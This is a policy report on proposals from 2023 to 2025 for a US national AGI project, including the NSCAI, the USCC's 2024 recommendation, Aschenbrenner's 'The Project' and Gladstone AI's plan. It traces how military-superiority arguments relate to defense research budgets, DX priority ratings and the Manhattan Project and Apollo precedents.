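# Military-superiority rationales in proposals for a national AGI project

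## What a national AGI project is and how American military research is bought

A national AGI project is an effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that a government funds, directs or controls, either in its own laboratories or through contracts with companies. Between 2023 and 2025, a congressional commission, a former OpenAI researcher and others proposed that the United States start one. Several of them argued that whoever builds AGI first would gain a decisive military advantage over rival states, by which they meant China. Justifying a project this way might push it toward weapons and intelligence tools even if nobody decided that it should make them, depending partly on how the American government organizes and pays for military research.

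### What the project would build, and who would run it

AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Writing about national projects doesn't always keep the two apart. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) stays close to the ordinary sense of "AGI", using it for AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities in all cognitive areas. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) defines AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and adds in the same sentence that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The first half of that definition describes AGI, but the second is much closer to superintelligence. A program ordered to build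 AGI could declare success well before it reached superintelligence, and an argument about military advantage that holds for superintelligence may not hold for a machine that is only as good as a competent professional.

AI of either kind would be dual use, meaning it would have both civilian and military uses. Nuclear fission is an older example. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited all of the Manhattan Project's research in 1946. It went on to oversee both nuclear weapons and civilian nuclear power, according to the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research office.

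As of late 2026, private companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, and investors and customers pay for most of the work. The heads of these companies decide whether to release a model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares this concentration of power to the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons.

Government control over this work could vary in degree. At the light end, officials let companies build what they like and ask them for information. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI took this approach, requiring companies training very large models to tell the government about their plans and safety tests, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Hardly anyone would call this kind of regulation a national project.

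The commission's version would go further by giving the executive branch broad multiyear authority to contract with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. The companies would presumably keep their staff and buildings, and the government would pay for the work it wanted.

Hastings-Woodhouse considers the extreme case, in which the government centralizes AGI development in a single project under its direct control. Even this need not involve nationalizing any company. She suggests the government might do it through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The government could compel companies to accept contracts, and could take up so much of the available computing power that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model. She concedes that this use of the law is contentious, especially without approval from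 Congress or the courts. A government could also build its own laboratory, as the Army did at Los Alamos.

These arrangements differ in who can refuse a task. A company under an ordinary contract has other customers and can turn work down, at some cost. The director of a government laboratory answers to the officials who set the work.

### The Manhattan Project as the model

The usual model for the proposals is the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. The commission asked for a "Manhattan Project-like program", and Gibbons notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright was calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" by February 2025. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009) outlines the original project's history. From 1939 some scientists warned that Germany might be building an atomic weapon. President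 Roosevelt gave tentative approval for an American one in January 1942 and final approval that December. The Army Corps of Engineers ran the work, with a design laboratory at Los Alamos, uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge and plutonium production at Hanford. The project paid for both fuels because nobody was sure which would work. The first estimate was about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project cost $2.2 billion through 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars. Congress knew almost nothing about it. The Secretary of War discouraged members from asking questions or visiting sites, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the project what amounted to a blank check. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945. It tested a plutonium bomb in July, and the United States dropped two bombs on Japan in August.

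### Rationale, mission and deliverable

A program's rationale is the reason it is funded. Its mission is what its staff are ordered to do. A deliverable is something the program must give to a named user, and others judge the program's success by it. In the Manhattan Project, the three matched so closely that people didn't need to distinguish them. The government feared a German atomic bomb and ordered its engineers to build an atomic bomb, and they delivered bombs to the military. The only mismatch came when Germany surrendered, which ended the rationale but left the mission and deliverable unchanged.

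Apollo, the NASA program that landed Americans on the Moon, is the standard case in which the three do not match. Its rationale was Cold War rivalry. Congress had created NASA in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and it agreed to fund Apollo in 1961, after the Soviet Union became the first nation to send a human into space. Stine describes how American leaders turned the threat of Soviet dominance in space into one specific goal, a Moon landing. The mission went to a civilian agency. Its main products were rockets and spacecraft for NASA's own use, and no military command had ordered them. The test of success was whether a crew could land on the Moon and come home alive, as Apollo 11's did in July 1969.

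The separation was not total. One of the five goals that NASA gives for Apollo was preeminence in space, which restates the rationale as a task. Another was to establish the technology "to meet other national interests in space", which could include military interests. Still, Apollo is decent evidence that rivalry with a hostile power can lead a government to fund a very large program that doesn't produce a weapon. Apollo cost $98 billion in 2008 dollars over fourteen fiscal years, more than four times as much as the Manhattan Project. In its peak year it took 2.2% of federal spending, compared with the Manhattan Project's 1%.

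A program under civilian control can still develop weapons, though one might conclude otherwise from Apollo. In 1946 Congress put a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of the country's atomic work, and developing nuclear weapons was part of its job. A program's output depends on what its managers must deliver and to whom, and the kind of agency that runs it is an imperfect guide to that.

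Stine compared the Manhattan Project and Apollo with the federal energy research that followed the oil embargo of 1973. That research also responded to a threat, and over 35 years it cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, more than either the Manhattan Project or Apollo, but observers have generally judged it less successful. Stine points to two differences. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had one concrete goal, while energy research had several that sometimes conflicted. The government was also the main user of the bomb and the Moon rocket, whereas new energy technology had to sell in a market. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which Congress set up in 1980 to back large projects that industry found too risky, closed in 1986 after energy prices fell and the Reagan administration withheld its support.

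An AGI project would not fit easily among these. "Acquire AGI" is a less definite goal than "land on the Moon", because there is no agreed test for AGI and the commission's own definition covers two quite different levels of ability. The likely builders also already sell their models to the public, so the government would be one customer among many. As worded, the commission's recommendation states a mission but doesn't name a user. Someone would have to specify the user later, and American military research has an established way of doing that.

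### From a requirement to a product

Military equipment usually starts, at least on paper, with a requirement, which is a written statement of something the armed forces need to do and cannot yet do well enough. The requirement identifies a user and sets the standard testers will use to judge the product. The same AI model, if it is good at finding flaws in software, could be used to meet two very different requirements. A command that conducts cyber operations might require a tool that breaks into a certain kind of enemy network within hours. The office that looks after the Defense Department's own networks might require a tool that finds the same flaws and repairs them. A program that had to meet only the first requirement would be building a weapon.

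The money comes from the department's budget for research, development, test and evaluation, which was $144.1 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Congress appropriates nearly all of it by organization, with separate accounts for services such as the Army and Navy and a defense-wide account that includes DARPA, which funds high-risk research. Budget documents also sort the money into eight numbered categories by type of work.

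| Code | Category | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| 6.1 | Basic research | Understanding fundamentals, with no product in mind |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Finding ways to meet a recognized need |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | Components and early prototypes for experiments |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | Prototypes for trials in realistic conditions |
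| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering a system to meet a set requirement |
| 6.6 | Management support | Running and supporting the research in the other categories |
| 6.7 | Operational systems development | Upgrades to equipment in service or approved for full production |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programs | Trials of a separate budget line for software, new in the fiscal 2021 request |

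The later a project is in the main sequence, the more closely its funding ties it to a user. The department defines basic research, the first stage, as study "without specific applications towards processes or products in mind", a definition reproduced in MITRE's *Budget Activity Codes*. Universities do more than half of this work. Category 6.7, by contrast, covers upgrades to systems that troops already have or that officials have cleared for full-rate production, according to the National Academies' *U.S. Army Futures Command Research Program Realignment* (2022).

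The Defense Department calls categories 6.1 to 6.3 its science and technology budget, and analysts treat it as funding the knowledge needed for future systems. In fiscal 2023 it came to $22.4 billion, or 16% of the $140.1 billion in the main research title of the appropriations act. Most of the rest went to categories 6.4, 6.5 and 6.7, which apply existing knowledge to products that meet the forces' current or near-term operational needs. An AGI effort inside the department's research budget could begin in the science and technology part, since training a general model resembles applied research more than missile engineering. But to get money from the larger, product-focused part, its managers would have to show an operational need.

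The categories are also less informative about secret work. The Congressional Research Service's breakdown counts all classified research under 6.7, so a classified AGI project would appear there as operational development even if its staff did basic research.

Transition is the stage at which a military user takes over a technology that a research office has shown to work. A service then has to put the technology into its own budget, buy it in quantity, train people on it and keep it running. Many promising technologies stall at this stage because no service has set money aside, a gap known as the "valley of death". Research managers therefore have an incentive to find a military user early and to shape the work to what that user wants.

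### The DX rating

A project that has a requirement and a budget can still have to wait for parts, and priority ratings are meant to shorten that wait. Under *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules, a defense order can carry one of two ratings, DO or DX. Suppliers must put a DO order ahead of any unrated order, and a DX order ahead of both. According to a guide from NDIA, a defense-industry association, the vast majority of Defense Department contracts carry a DO rating, while the Secretary of Defense designates very few programs for DX. That is presumably why the commission asked for DX ratings for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

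The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers the ratings, explains the process in a set of answers for suppliers, *Defense Priorities and Allocations System (DPAS)* (2024). Before a program's orders can be rated, the Secretary of Defense, Energy or Homeland Security must determine in writing that priority for the program is necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The buyer then needs written authority to use the rating. Each order must carry the rating, a delivery date, a signature and a certification statement; if one is missing, the supplier must treat the order as unrated. A supplier has ten working days to accept or reject a DX order in writing and fifteen for a DO order. If it cannot meet the delivery date, it must offer the earliest date it can. It may then put the same rating on its own orders to suppliers in the United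 States, which gives those orders the same priority.

A DX rating could matter a lot to an AGI project. A server manufacturer with a DX order would have to schedule it ahead of conflicting orders from commercial cloud companies, and could pass the rating on to the makers of its power equipment. The authority binds every company located in the United States, including foreign-owned ones, but none abroad. A rating might move the project to the head of an American chip designer's delivery list, but it could not make a factory in Taiwan produce more chips.

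A product can also receive a priority rating without being a weapon. The priority power has sped up some military goods, including the B-2 bomber and mine-resistant vehicles, according to The Conference Board, a business research group. But the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) recounts that the first Trump administration and the Biden administration also used the Defense Production Act to prioritize vaccine contracts during the COVID-19 pandemic. "National defense" has a broad meaning in this law, so an official finding that AGI serves it would not determine what the project had to deliver.

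Most of the Defense Production Act's powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026. In August a draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included an extension. The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining* (2026) reports that President Trump invoked the Act's financial incentives for oil production on October 22, so at least some of the powers appear to have survived. A longer-term bill, which a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April, would renew the Act until 2031 and narrow the priority power. At present the president can use that power when he judges it necessary or appropriate for national defense. The bill would also require a declared national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. A president who wanted DX ratings for an AGI project would probably have to declare a national emergency.

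## How the National Security Commission on AI framed AI as military competition with China

In March 2021, the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) argued at length for beating China in AI. Congress had created NSCAI, as it had the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which asked for a Manhattan Project-like program in 2024. NSCAI didn't propose a national AGI project, and its members thought AGI was far off. Its case for military competition is a useful baseline because it shows how much of the later argument was already in place before AGI became part of it.

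### The commissioners and how they worked

Congress created NSCAI through the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, which became law in August 2018. According to the *Preface* to NSCAI's final report, the act required the commissioners to recommend ways of advancing AI "to comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States". It also listed subjects for them to examine, including competitiveness, research funding, the workforce, ethics and the risks of military use. Much of the framing therefore came from Congress, since a panel with this assignment was likely to describe AI as a security problem.

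The Washington Times (2021) reported that members of Congress, the secretary of defense and the secretary of commerce chose the fifteen commissioners. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. Several others held senior posts at companies that sell computing to the government. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Andrew Moore led AI work at Google's cloud division. Chris Darby headed In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for the intelligence agencies. The rest came mostly from research institutes, universities and government.

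The commission began work in the spring of 2019. Federal agencies lent it civilian and military staff, according to NSCAI's *Letter from the Executive Director*, so Pentagon personnel helped draft its advice to the Pentagon. The commissioners wanted Congress to act before they had finished, so they issued an initial report that July, interim reports in November 2019 and October 2020, and memos in between. They framed AI as a contest early on. In NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), they said they were determined to speed up American efforts "to win the AI competition". They unanimously approved the final report on March 1, 2021, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The report is more than 700 pages long.

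### From faster machines to a larger state role

NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) starts from the claim that a machine able to perceive, decide and act faster and more accurately than a person gives its owner an advantage in any field, including war. The commissioners expected data, computing power, algorithms and secure systems to matter more in battle, and the size of a force and its stock of arms to matter less. AI would also cut the time for a decision from minutes to seconds. No human operator could keep up with drone swarms or automated cyberattacks at that speed, so a country without military AI couldn't defend itself. This last step is important to the argument because it makes adopting AI look compulsory even for a country that only wants to defend itself.

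The commissioners then argued that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2030, a goal its government had set in 2017 and was pursuing with money, favored companies and espionage. Its military hoped to get around American conventional strength by jumping to a new generation of weapons, such as swarming drones for use against the U.S. Navy. In the draft, the commissioners wrote that China was already equal to the United States in some areas and could overtake it within a decade. They cited weaker evidence for these two claims than the draft's tone suggests. They drew the assessment of China's current standing from an August 2020 essay that Schmidt himself had written with the political scientist Graham Allison, and the ten-year forecast from a media company's index of national AI strength.

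NSCAI thought the American lead was short partly for reasons that had little to do with Chinese research. Its *Final Report* warned that the armed forces could lose their technical advantage within ten years unless they adopted AI faster, and the draft describes the government as behind private business in most uses of AI. The hardware was also vulnerable because, as Schmidt and Work pointed out in their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, the vast majority of cutting-edge chips came from a single plant separated from China by 110 miles of water.

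The commissioners wanted most AI progress to stay with companies and universities, but they doubted that even the largest technology firms could match the Chinese government's resources. They therefore called for a "hybrid approach" in which the White House would set a strategy and the federal government would fund research that would not attract private money.

Part of this reasoning is in tension with the rest. In the draft, the commissioners also described AI tools as often public, inexpensive and spreading fast, and called putting them to use "a slog even after the science is settled". If that is right, a research lead might not last long or achieve much by itself, and the advantage would go to whichever military adopted the technology best. The commissioners made nearly the same point at the end of the draft's introduction, where they wrote that whoever first turns AI developments into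 applications will have the advantage. In the matching passage of the final executive summary, they left out applications and wrote that advances in AI build on themselves and "confer significant first-mover advantages". They may have meant nothing by the change, but the final wording is much closer to the argument for racing to AGI.

### The recommendations

The commission's best-known demand was that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies become "AI-ready" by 2025. For the military, this meant shared digital infrastructure, troops with basic digital skills, faster purchasing and new ideas about how to fight. The largest sums the report proposed were for research and chips.

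| Recommendation | Sum | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Increase Defense Department AI research | $8 billion a year, from about $1.5 billion | 2025 |
| Double nondefense AI research every year | $32 billion a year at the end | 2026 |
| Subsidize chip factories in the United States | Perhaps $35 billion | None given |
| Create a dedicated AI fund in the Defense Department | $200 million | None given |

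Marine Corps Times' *Wakeup call report calls for massive AI investments to counter China* (2021) gives the figure for current military spending, and NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table* gives the one for the AI fund. Civilian spending would have doubled every year to reach $32 billion in 2026, which implies a base of about $1 billion in 2021, so it would have risen far more steeply than military spending. According to Federal Budget IQ's breakdown of the requests by agency (2021), DARPA would have received $500 million in fiscal 2022 and another $4.6 billion in later years.

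Schmidt and Work called the $40 billion for AI research, which equals the military and civilian targets combined, "a modest down payment". They expected federal spending to reach hundreds of billions in the following years. They compared this spending to the Interstate Highway System, for which Congress committed $10 billion in 1956 ($96 billion in 2021 dollars).

The commission also recommended creating a Technology Competitiveness Council in the White House, led by the vice president, and a Digital Service Academy to train technologists for government. It urged Congress to make it easier for skilled immigrants to stay. It wanted the government to coordinate export controls on chipmaking equipment with allies, to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chips. It also proposed a government task force and a round-the-clock operations center to deal with digital disinformation.

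### Autonomous weapons

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the fourth chapter of NSCAI's report, the commissioners accepted the use of AI in weapons and judged that properly tested autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war if a commander or operator authorizes their use. Once a person had approved an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon could carry out the remaining steps alone. How often it needed further approval would depend on the setting. A weapon that spends a long time in a city might need approval frequently, while one operating underwater might need it much less. The commissioners trusted the Pentagon's existing rules, under which senior officials must approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development begins and again before troops receive it.

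The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Governments had discussed these weapons at the United Nations since 2014 without agreeing on a definition. Checking compliance would mean letting foreign inspectors read the weapons' code, which no military would accept. The commissioners also expected Russia and China to sign a treaty and then ignore it, while democracies obeyed it. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* criticized the chapter on humanitarian grounds. It argued that these weapons are hard to predict because their users don't choose specific targets, and that the commissioners had considered how this unpredictability affects the stability of a crisis more closely than how it affects civilians.

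The commissioners wanted the United States to declare that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to do the same. They conceded that nobody could verify such a pledge, but thought it could still reduce the fear that pushes countries toward risky automation. Yet they had counted the lack of verification as a major objection to a weapons ban. They probably treated the two differently because the pledge restated existing American policy, while a ban would have taken away weapons they wanted.

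They had noted that Chinese participants in unofficial talks were reluctant to make a nuclear commitment, but in November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### AGI and the crash project that NSCAI did not propose

The commissioners finished the report in early 2021, more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The most advanced language models were then about as capable as GPT-3, a 2020 OpenAI model that could produce fluent text but made frequent mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the background chapter of NSCAI's final report, cites the GPT-3 paper as an example of recent progress that few had predicted. The commissioners were thinking mainly of systems that do a narrow task well, such as recognizing objects in drone footage or sorting through intercepted data.

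The commissioners discussed AGI briefly in the January draft, describing it as a phrase some researchers use for the goal of extending AI beyond narrow expertise. They expected more general AI to have an enormous effect on the economy and security if anyone achieved it, but added that breakthroughs were "decades away and in no way guaranteed". They wrote that the United States "should not shy away" from working toward such systems as a long-term goal, but they didn't attach a date or program to it.

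None of the report's sixteen chapters is about building AGI, and the report's structure suggests it was not proposing a single crash project. The executive summary opens by stating that the race for AI supremacy "is not like the space race to the moon" and that AI is not a single breakthrough like a stealth bomber. The proposed National AI Research Infrastructure would have given researchers across the country access to cloud computing, test sites and open data, whereas a crash program would probably gather the computing power in one place, perhaps in secret. The commissioners wanted the White House to lead by coordinating many separate efforts.

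NSCAI's position only partly supports the later proposals for a national AGI project. Its members agreed that the United States must stay ahead of China, that the government must spend much more and that AI would decide future wars. They did not argue that a single AI system would decide the competition with China, and without that claim there is much less reason to put everything into one project.

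### How much of the case was military

NSCAI gave three reasons for spending on AI: AI would decide wars, it would drive the economy, and the country that led in it would spread either democratic or authoritarian ways of using it. Reporters disagreed about what NSCAI emphasized. FedScoop's *In final report, commission makes plea for DOD to field AI fast* described the main message as a warning that the Pentagon must adopt AI quickly or risk losing the next big war. Inside Defense described a broader document that covered most subjects "through the lens of competition with China".

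The chapter count supports the broader reading. In the outline of NSCAI's *The Final Report*, the first seven chapters cover threats, military foundations, warfare, autonomous weapons, intelligence, government staff and the testing of AI systems. Seven chapters in the second half cover economic and technological competition, from immigration to patents and chips. The other two are mainly about democratic values, one on civil liberties at home and one on the international order. This sorting is rough, since better testing and more skilled staff would also help civilian agencies.

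The military share is smaller when measured by money. Defense research is $8 billion of the $40 billion a year, or 20%. Including the chip subsidy in the total lowers the share to about 11%, though this mixes annual targets with what is presumably a one-time cost. Money is also a poor measure of how much the commissioners cared about the values chapters, because the recommendations there are mostly for oversight, audits and diplomacy, which cost little.

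Still, the military case mattered more than a fifth of the money suggests, because the commissioners also used it to justify civilian spending. They argued for chip factories partly on the ground that defense systems depend on imported chips, and they called patent policy a national security priority. Even their argument from values depended on the rivalry, since its main example was China's use of AI to monitor its citizens and repress the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. NSCAI's rationale was therefore almost entirely strategic, even though most of the research money it sought was not for military users. This is evidence against a simple rule that a superiority rationale leads to weapons, at least at the recommendation stage.

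### Critics and replies

The commission included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, which all sell cloud services, and it recommended shared cloud access for researchers and a fund to help the Pentagon buy commercial AI faster. CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had also invested in AI start-ups while he was chair. His spokesperson replied that he had followed all the rules. Schmidt and Work had defended having business leaders on the panel in general terms, saying those leaders knew from experience that large institutions can adopt AI. This is a fair reason to hear from them, but it doesn't remove their financial interest, and the recommendations to buy commercial products deserve more suspicion than, say, the ones on nuclear weapons.

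Critics also objected to secrecy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, sued NSCAI in 2019 for access to its records and meetings. A federal judge ruled that December that the Freedom of Information Act applied to the commission, and in June 2020 that the law on open advisory meetings did too. In their preface, the commissioners presented openness as their own commitment and didn't mention the lawsuit. They listed five public sessions with about fifteen hours of deliberation, more than 2,500 pages released in response to information requests, and over 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. That is a decent record by the end, but fifteen hours is not much for a report of this size, and the commissioners must have settled most of it outside those sessions.

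The objection most relevant to later AGI proposals was to the race itself. According to The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race*, the report strengthened a belief already common in both parties that the United States was in a long struggle with China for global supremacy. The Future of Life Institute (2020), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had asked the commissioners the previous October to include pandemics and other non-traditional threats in their main work. The final executive summary makes biosecurity a top-tier priority and cites COVID-19 and climate change as reasons to broaden the idea of national security, but no chapter is mainly about either.

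The commissioners replied that the United States could compete with China "without ending collaborative AI research and severing all technology commerce", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China*. They also wanted talks with Beijing and Moscow on how AI might cause a crisis to escalate. An assessment in Defense One (2021) welcomed the report as the start of a much-needed national strategy for technology as a whole. The critics and the commissioners mostly agreed that a race could be dangerous. The commissioners warned that pressure to keep up could lead countries to field untested weapons, but they thought the race was already under way and that American restraint wouldn't stop it.

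### Laws and a successor

By the commissioners' own account, Congress adopted a number of NSCAI's recommendations in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021, before the final report appeared. That act set up a task force to plan a shared national research resource for AI, and it authorized subsidies for chip factories but did not fund them. The CHIPS and Science Act provided the money in August 2022, with $39 billion in manufacturing incentives, slightly more than NSCAI had suggested. Chipmakers and many members of Congress had pushed for the same thing, so NSCAI deserves only part of the credit. Congress had still not met NSCAI's proposed target of $32 billion a year for civilian research in May 2024, when a bipartisan group of senators led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, urged it to do so.

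The commission shut down in 2021, but much of its team stayed together. That year Schmidt founded a successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, and NSCAI's former executive director, Yll Bajraktari, became its head. AI Today (2025) credits the project's form to Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. Its model was a privately funded study he directed for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund in the 1950s, which brought together experts from business, the military and universities, and whose reports influenced several presidents.

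The new body kept the commission's premise that technology would decide the contest with China. Its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), focused on how the United States should prepare for 2025 to 2030. Unlike the commission, the new body was a private organization with no mandate from Congress and no duty to hold open meetings or release its records. It could choose its own subjects, which in its later memos came to include AGI.

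## The proposals of 2023 to 2025 and the reasons each gives

By January 2025, when the Special Competitive Studies Project took up AGI, a defense contractor, a former OpenAI researcher, some of Donald Trump's allies and a congressional commission had already called for or predicted a much larger national effort on AI. A security consultancy followed in April. They all thought AI could decide whether the United States stayed ahead of its rivals, but they wanted different things built, and only some of them said what the armed forces would get.

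### The authors and their interests

Alexander Karp is chief executive of Palantir, whose software helps American and allied forces choose targets and plan missions. His New York Times essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023) opposed a pause in the development of advanced AI, which more than 33,000 people had called for in an open letter. He complained that engineers who happily worked on advertising refused to work for the Marines. He admitted that Palantir had a stake in the debate, and Fortune (2023) noted that Palantir had stepped in when Google's employees forced their company out of a Pentagon AI project in 2018. In February 2025 he and a colleague, Nicholas Zamiska, published *The Technological Republic*. An excerpt from the book called for a new Manhattan Project to build military AI.

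In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays predicting superintelligence by about 2030. Its chapter *The Project* argues that the government will end up running the development of superintelligence.

The draft executive order is known only from The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024). An anonymous source told the newspaper that employees of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank led by former Trump officials, had been involved. The institute replied that the draft was not its official position and that it received thousands of such ideas. Trump's campaign pointed to an earlier statement that only he or his authorized staff could announce policy. The draft is therefore weak evidence of what Trump himself wanted.

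The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission has the most formal standing of the group. Congress created it in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. All twelve members approved its November 2024 report, which puts AGI first among its 32 recommendations.

The Special Competitive Studies Project wrote a set of memos for the incoming president. One, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), is entirely about winning AGI, and another, on the armed forces, devotes one of its six objectives to AGI.

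The longest proposal came from Gladstone AI, a small company run by two brothers, which had earlier advised the State Department on AI risks. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on a year of work and more than 100 interviews with AI researchers, intelligence officers, special forces operators, lawyers and others. It quotes most of these people anonymously and blacks out many passages, so outsiders cannot check much of its evidence.

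### A race to AGI with no stated use

The commission's AGI recommendation is about 130 words long. The commissioners asked Congress to fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, and they listed the multiyear contracts and the DX rating as steps. They named no weapon, intelligence use, civilian product or safety measure. They didn't choose an agency to lead the program, and they didn't mention China, the subject of the report, in this recommendation. They gave a task to only one official, the secretary of defense, who would provide the DX rating.

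The commissioners were much more specific about another proposal on the same page, a task force to limit China's access to advanced technology. They said it should report to the national security adviser, have its own budget and staff, and include people from five named departments and the intelligence agencies. They also proposed a thirty-day deadline for giving Congress information about certain export licenses. They may have known more about AGI than they published, since they received secret briefings and can put material from them in a classified annex. But their public recommendation for an AGI program leaves Congress to decide the program's purpose.

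The commissioners gave "U.S. AGI leadership" as the reason, but they also didn't explain what the United States would do with it. The comparison with the Manhattan Project and the choice of the defense secretary suggest a military use, but neither commits the program to a weapon. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised Karp at Palantir, told reporters that China was racing toward AGI. That would be a reason to hurry, but it also leaves open what the program would build.

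The commission's definition of AGI makes the program even harder to pin down because it shifts to describing superintelligence halfway through. The commissioners presented the definition as the generally accepted one and did not say whether "human" abilities meant an average adult's or an expert's. If Congress copied the whole definition into law, officials could treat a system that matched skilled professionals at everything as a failure and keep racing. The Washington Times (2024) quoted the commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest minds, but the executive summary has "surpass", so two versions may have been in circulation.

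Others changed the definition when they borrowed it. The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* cites the commission but drops the requirement that AGI beat the sharpest minds, describing it as equal or superior to people in "most, if not all" cognitive domains and tasks. The project's AGI memo relies on a scale of AGI levels that researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. The lowest level covers systems about as good as an unskilled person. The researchers put that year's chatbots in it, so on their scale the United States already had AGI before anyone proposed a program to acquire it.

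### Defense first and civilian uses later

Aschenbrenner was far more explicit, writing that the project would be "integrally a defense project" whatever its legal form. He expected superintelligence to make the whole American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He also thought a lead of a few months could decide a war, and elsewhere in the series he used the Gulf War to support this claim.

He put defensive uses first. The project would begin with countermeasures to superhuman hackers, new biological weapons, other groups' rogue AI projects and drone swarms stealthy enough to destroy American nuclear forces in a surprise attack. But he also expected it to replace American forces wholesale within years. It would help enforce a nonproliferation regime and prevent Russia, North Korea, Iran and terrorist groups from using superintelligence to develop their own weapons. A tool that breaks into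 a rival's laboratory and disables its AI is an offensive weapon, even if its users only want to protect themselves. His priority for defense seems sincere, but the project's engineers would still have to work on weapons.

Aschenbrenner expected civilian uses to come once "the initial peril has passed", but he didn't say who would decide that it had. Private companies would then develop those uses freely, while the government kept the military uses to itself. His precedents were nuclear power, which followed the bomb, and the Boeing 707 airliner, which drew on technology from Boeing's bombers. Both did grow out of weapons programs, but they took a while. The first full-scale American nuclear power station opened in 1957, twelve years after the bombing of Japan, and airlines began flying the 707 in 1958.

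AI also differs from the precedents in the order of government and public use. Nuclear fission reached the public after the government had built the first bombs. Frontier AI companies already sell their models to the public, so a project like the one Aschenbrenner proposes would have to withhold new abilities that customers could otherwise have bought.

He presented most of this as a forecast, calling his main claim "not normative, but descriptive." He expected some demonstration of what AI could do, perhaps a system that helped novices make biological weapons, to frighten officials, and a government project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. In the phrase about a defense project, then, he may be predicting that Washington will treat superintelligence as a weapon without recommending it. His prediction gives some support to the idea that defense would be the default.

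In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a government AGI project was the only sane option, because startups could never protect superintelligence from Chinese spies and no chief executive should command so much power. He thought the project was inevitable and wanted the government to start early so that it would have time to prepare. But he expected the government to be probably late and clumsy, and he called its competence perhaps the most important open question. He expected the project to begin in late 2026 at the earliest, so it is too soon to say whether he was right.

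### The weapons and operations that others named

Harris and Harris tied their project to actual operations more closely than anyone else. They wanted it to develop AI-powered "denial capabilities", meaning ways to stop adversaries from doing something, though they redacted the details. The project would first delay China's progress, then secure American laboratories against theft, and only then push research toward a superintelligence that people could control. American operators would use each new capability against rival AI programs as it appeared, and the intelligence they brought back would help decide what the project built next, so the project would have military and intelligence users from its first day.

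Their argument for this starts with the vulnerability of data centers. Special forces operators who toured one estimated that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion facility, and its security lead thought repairs would take at least six months. Sabotage could also help thieves, because a project that lost a well-protected data center in the middle of a race would have to stop or move its models somewhere less secure. Harris and Harris concluded that no defenses would be strong enough and that the United States had to take offensive action against its adversaries from the start.

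The argument is weakest where it moves from poor security to offensive operations. Harris and Harris also reported that the cheap attack had a fairly cheap fix, costing a few hundred thousand dollars, which supports building the fix. Their case for attacking rival programs relies heavily on former special forces and intelligence operators, who know a great deal about sabotage but have spent their careers on offense. These operators may well be right about how exposed the data centers are, but that doesn't make them right about the remedy.

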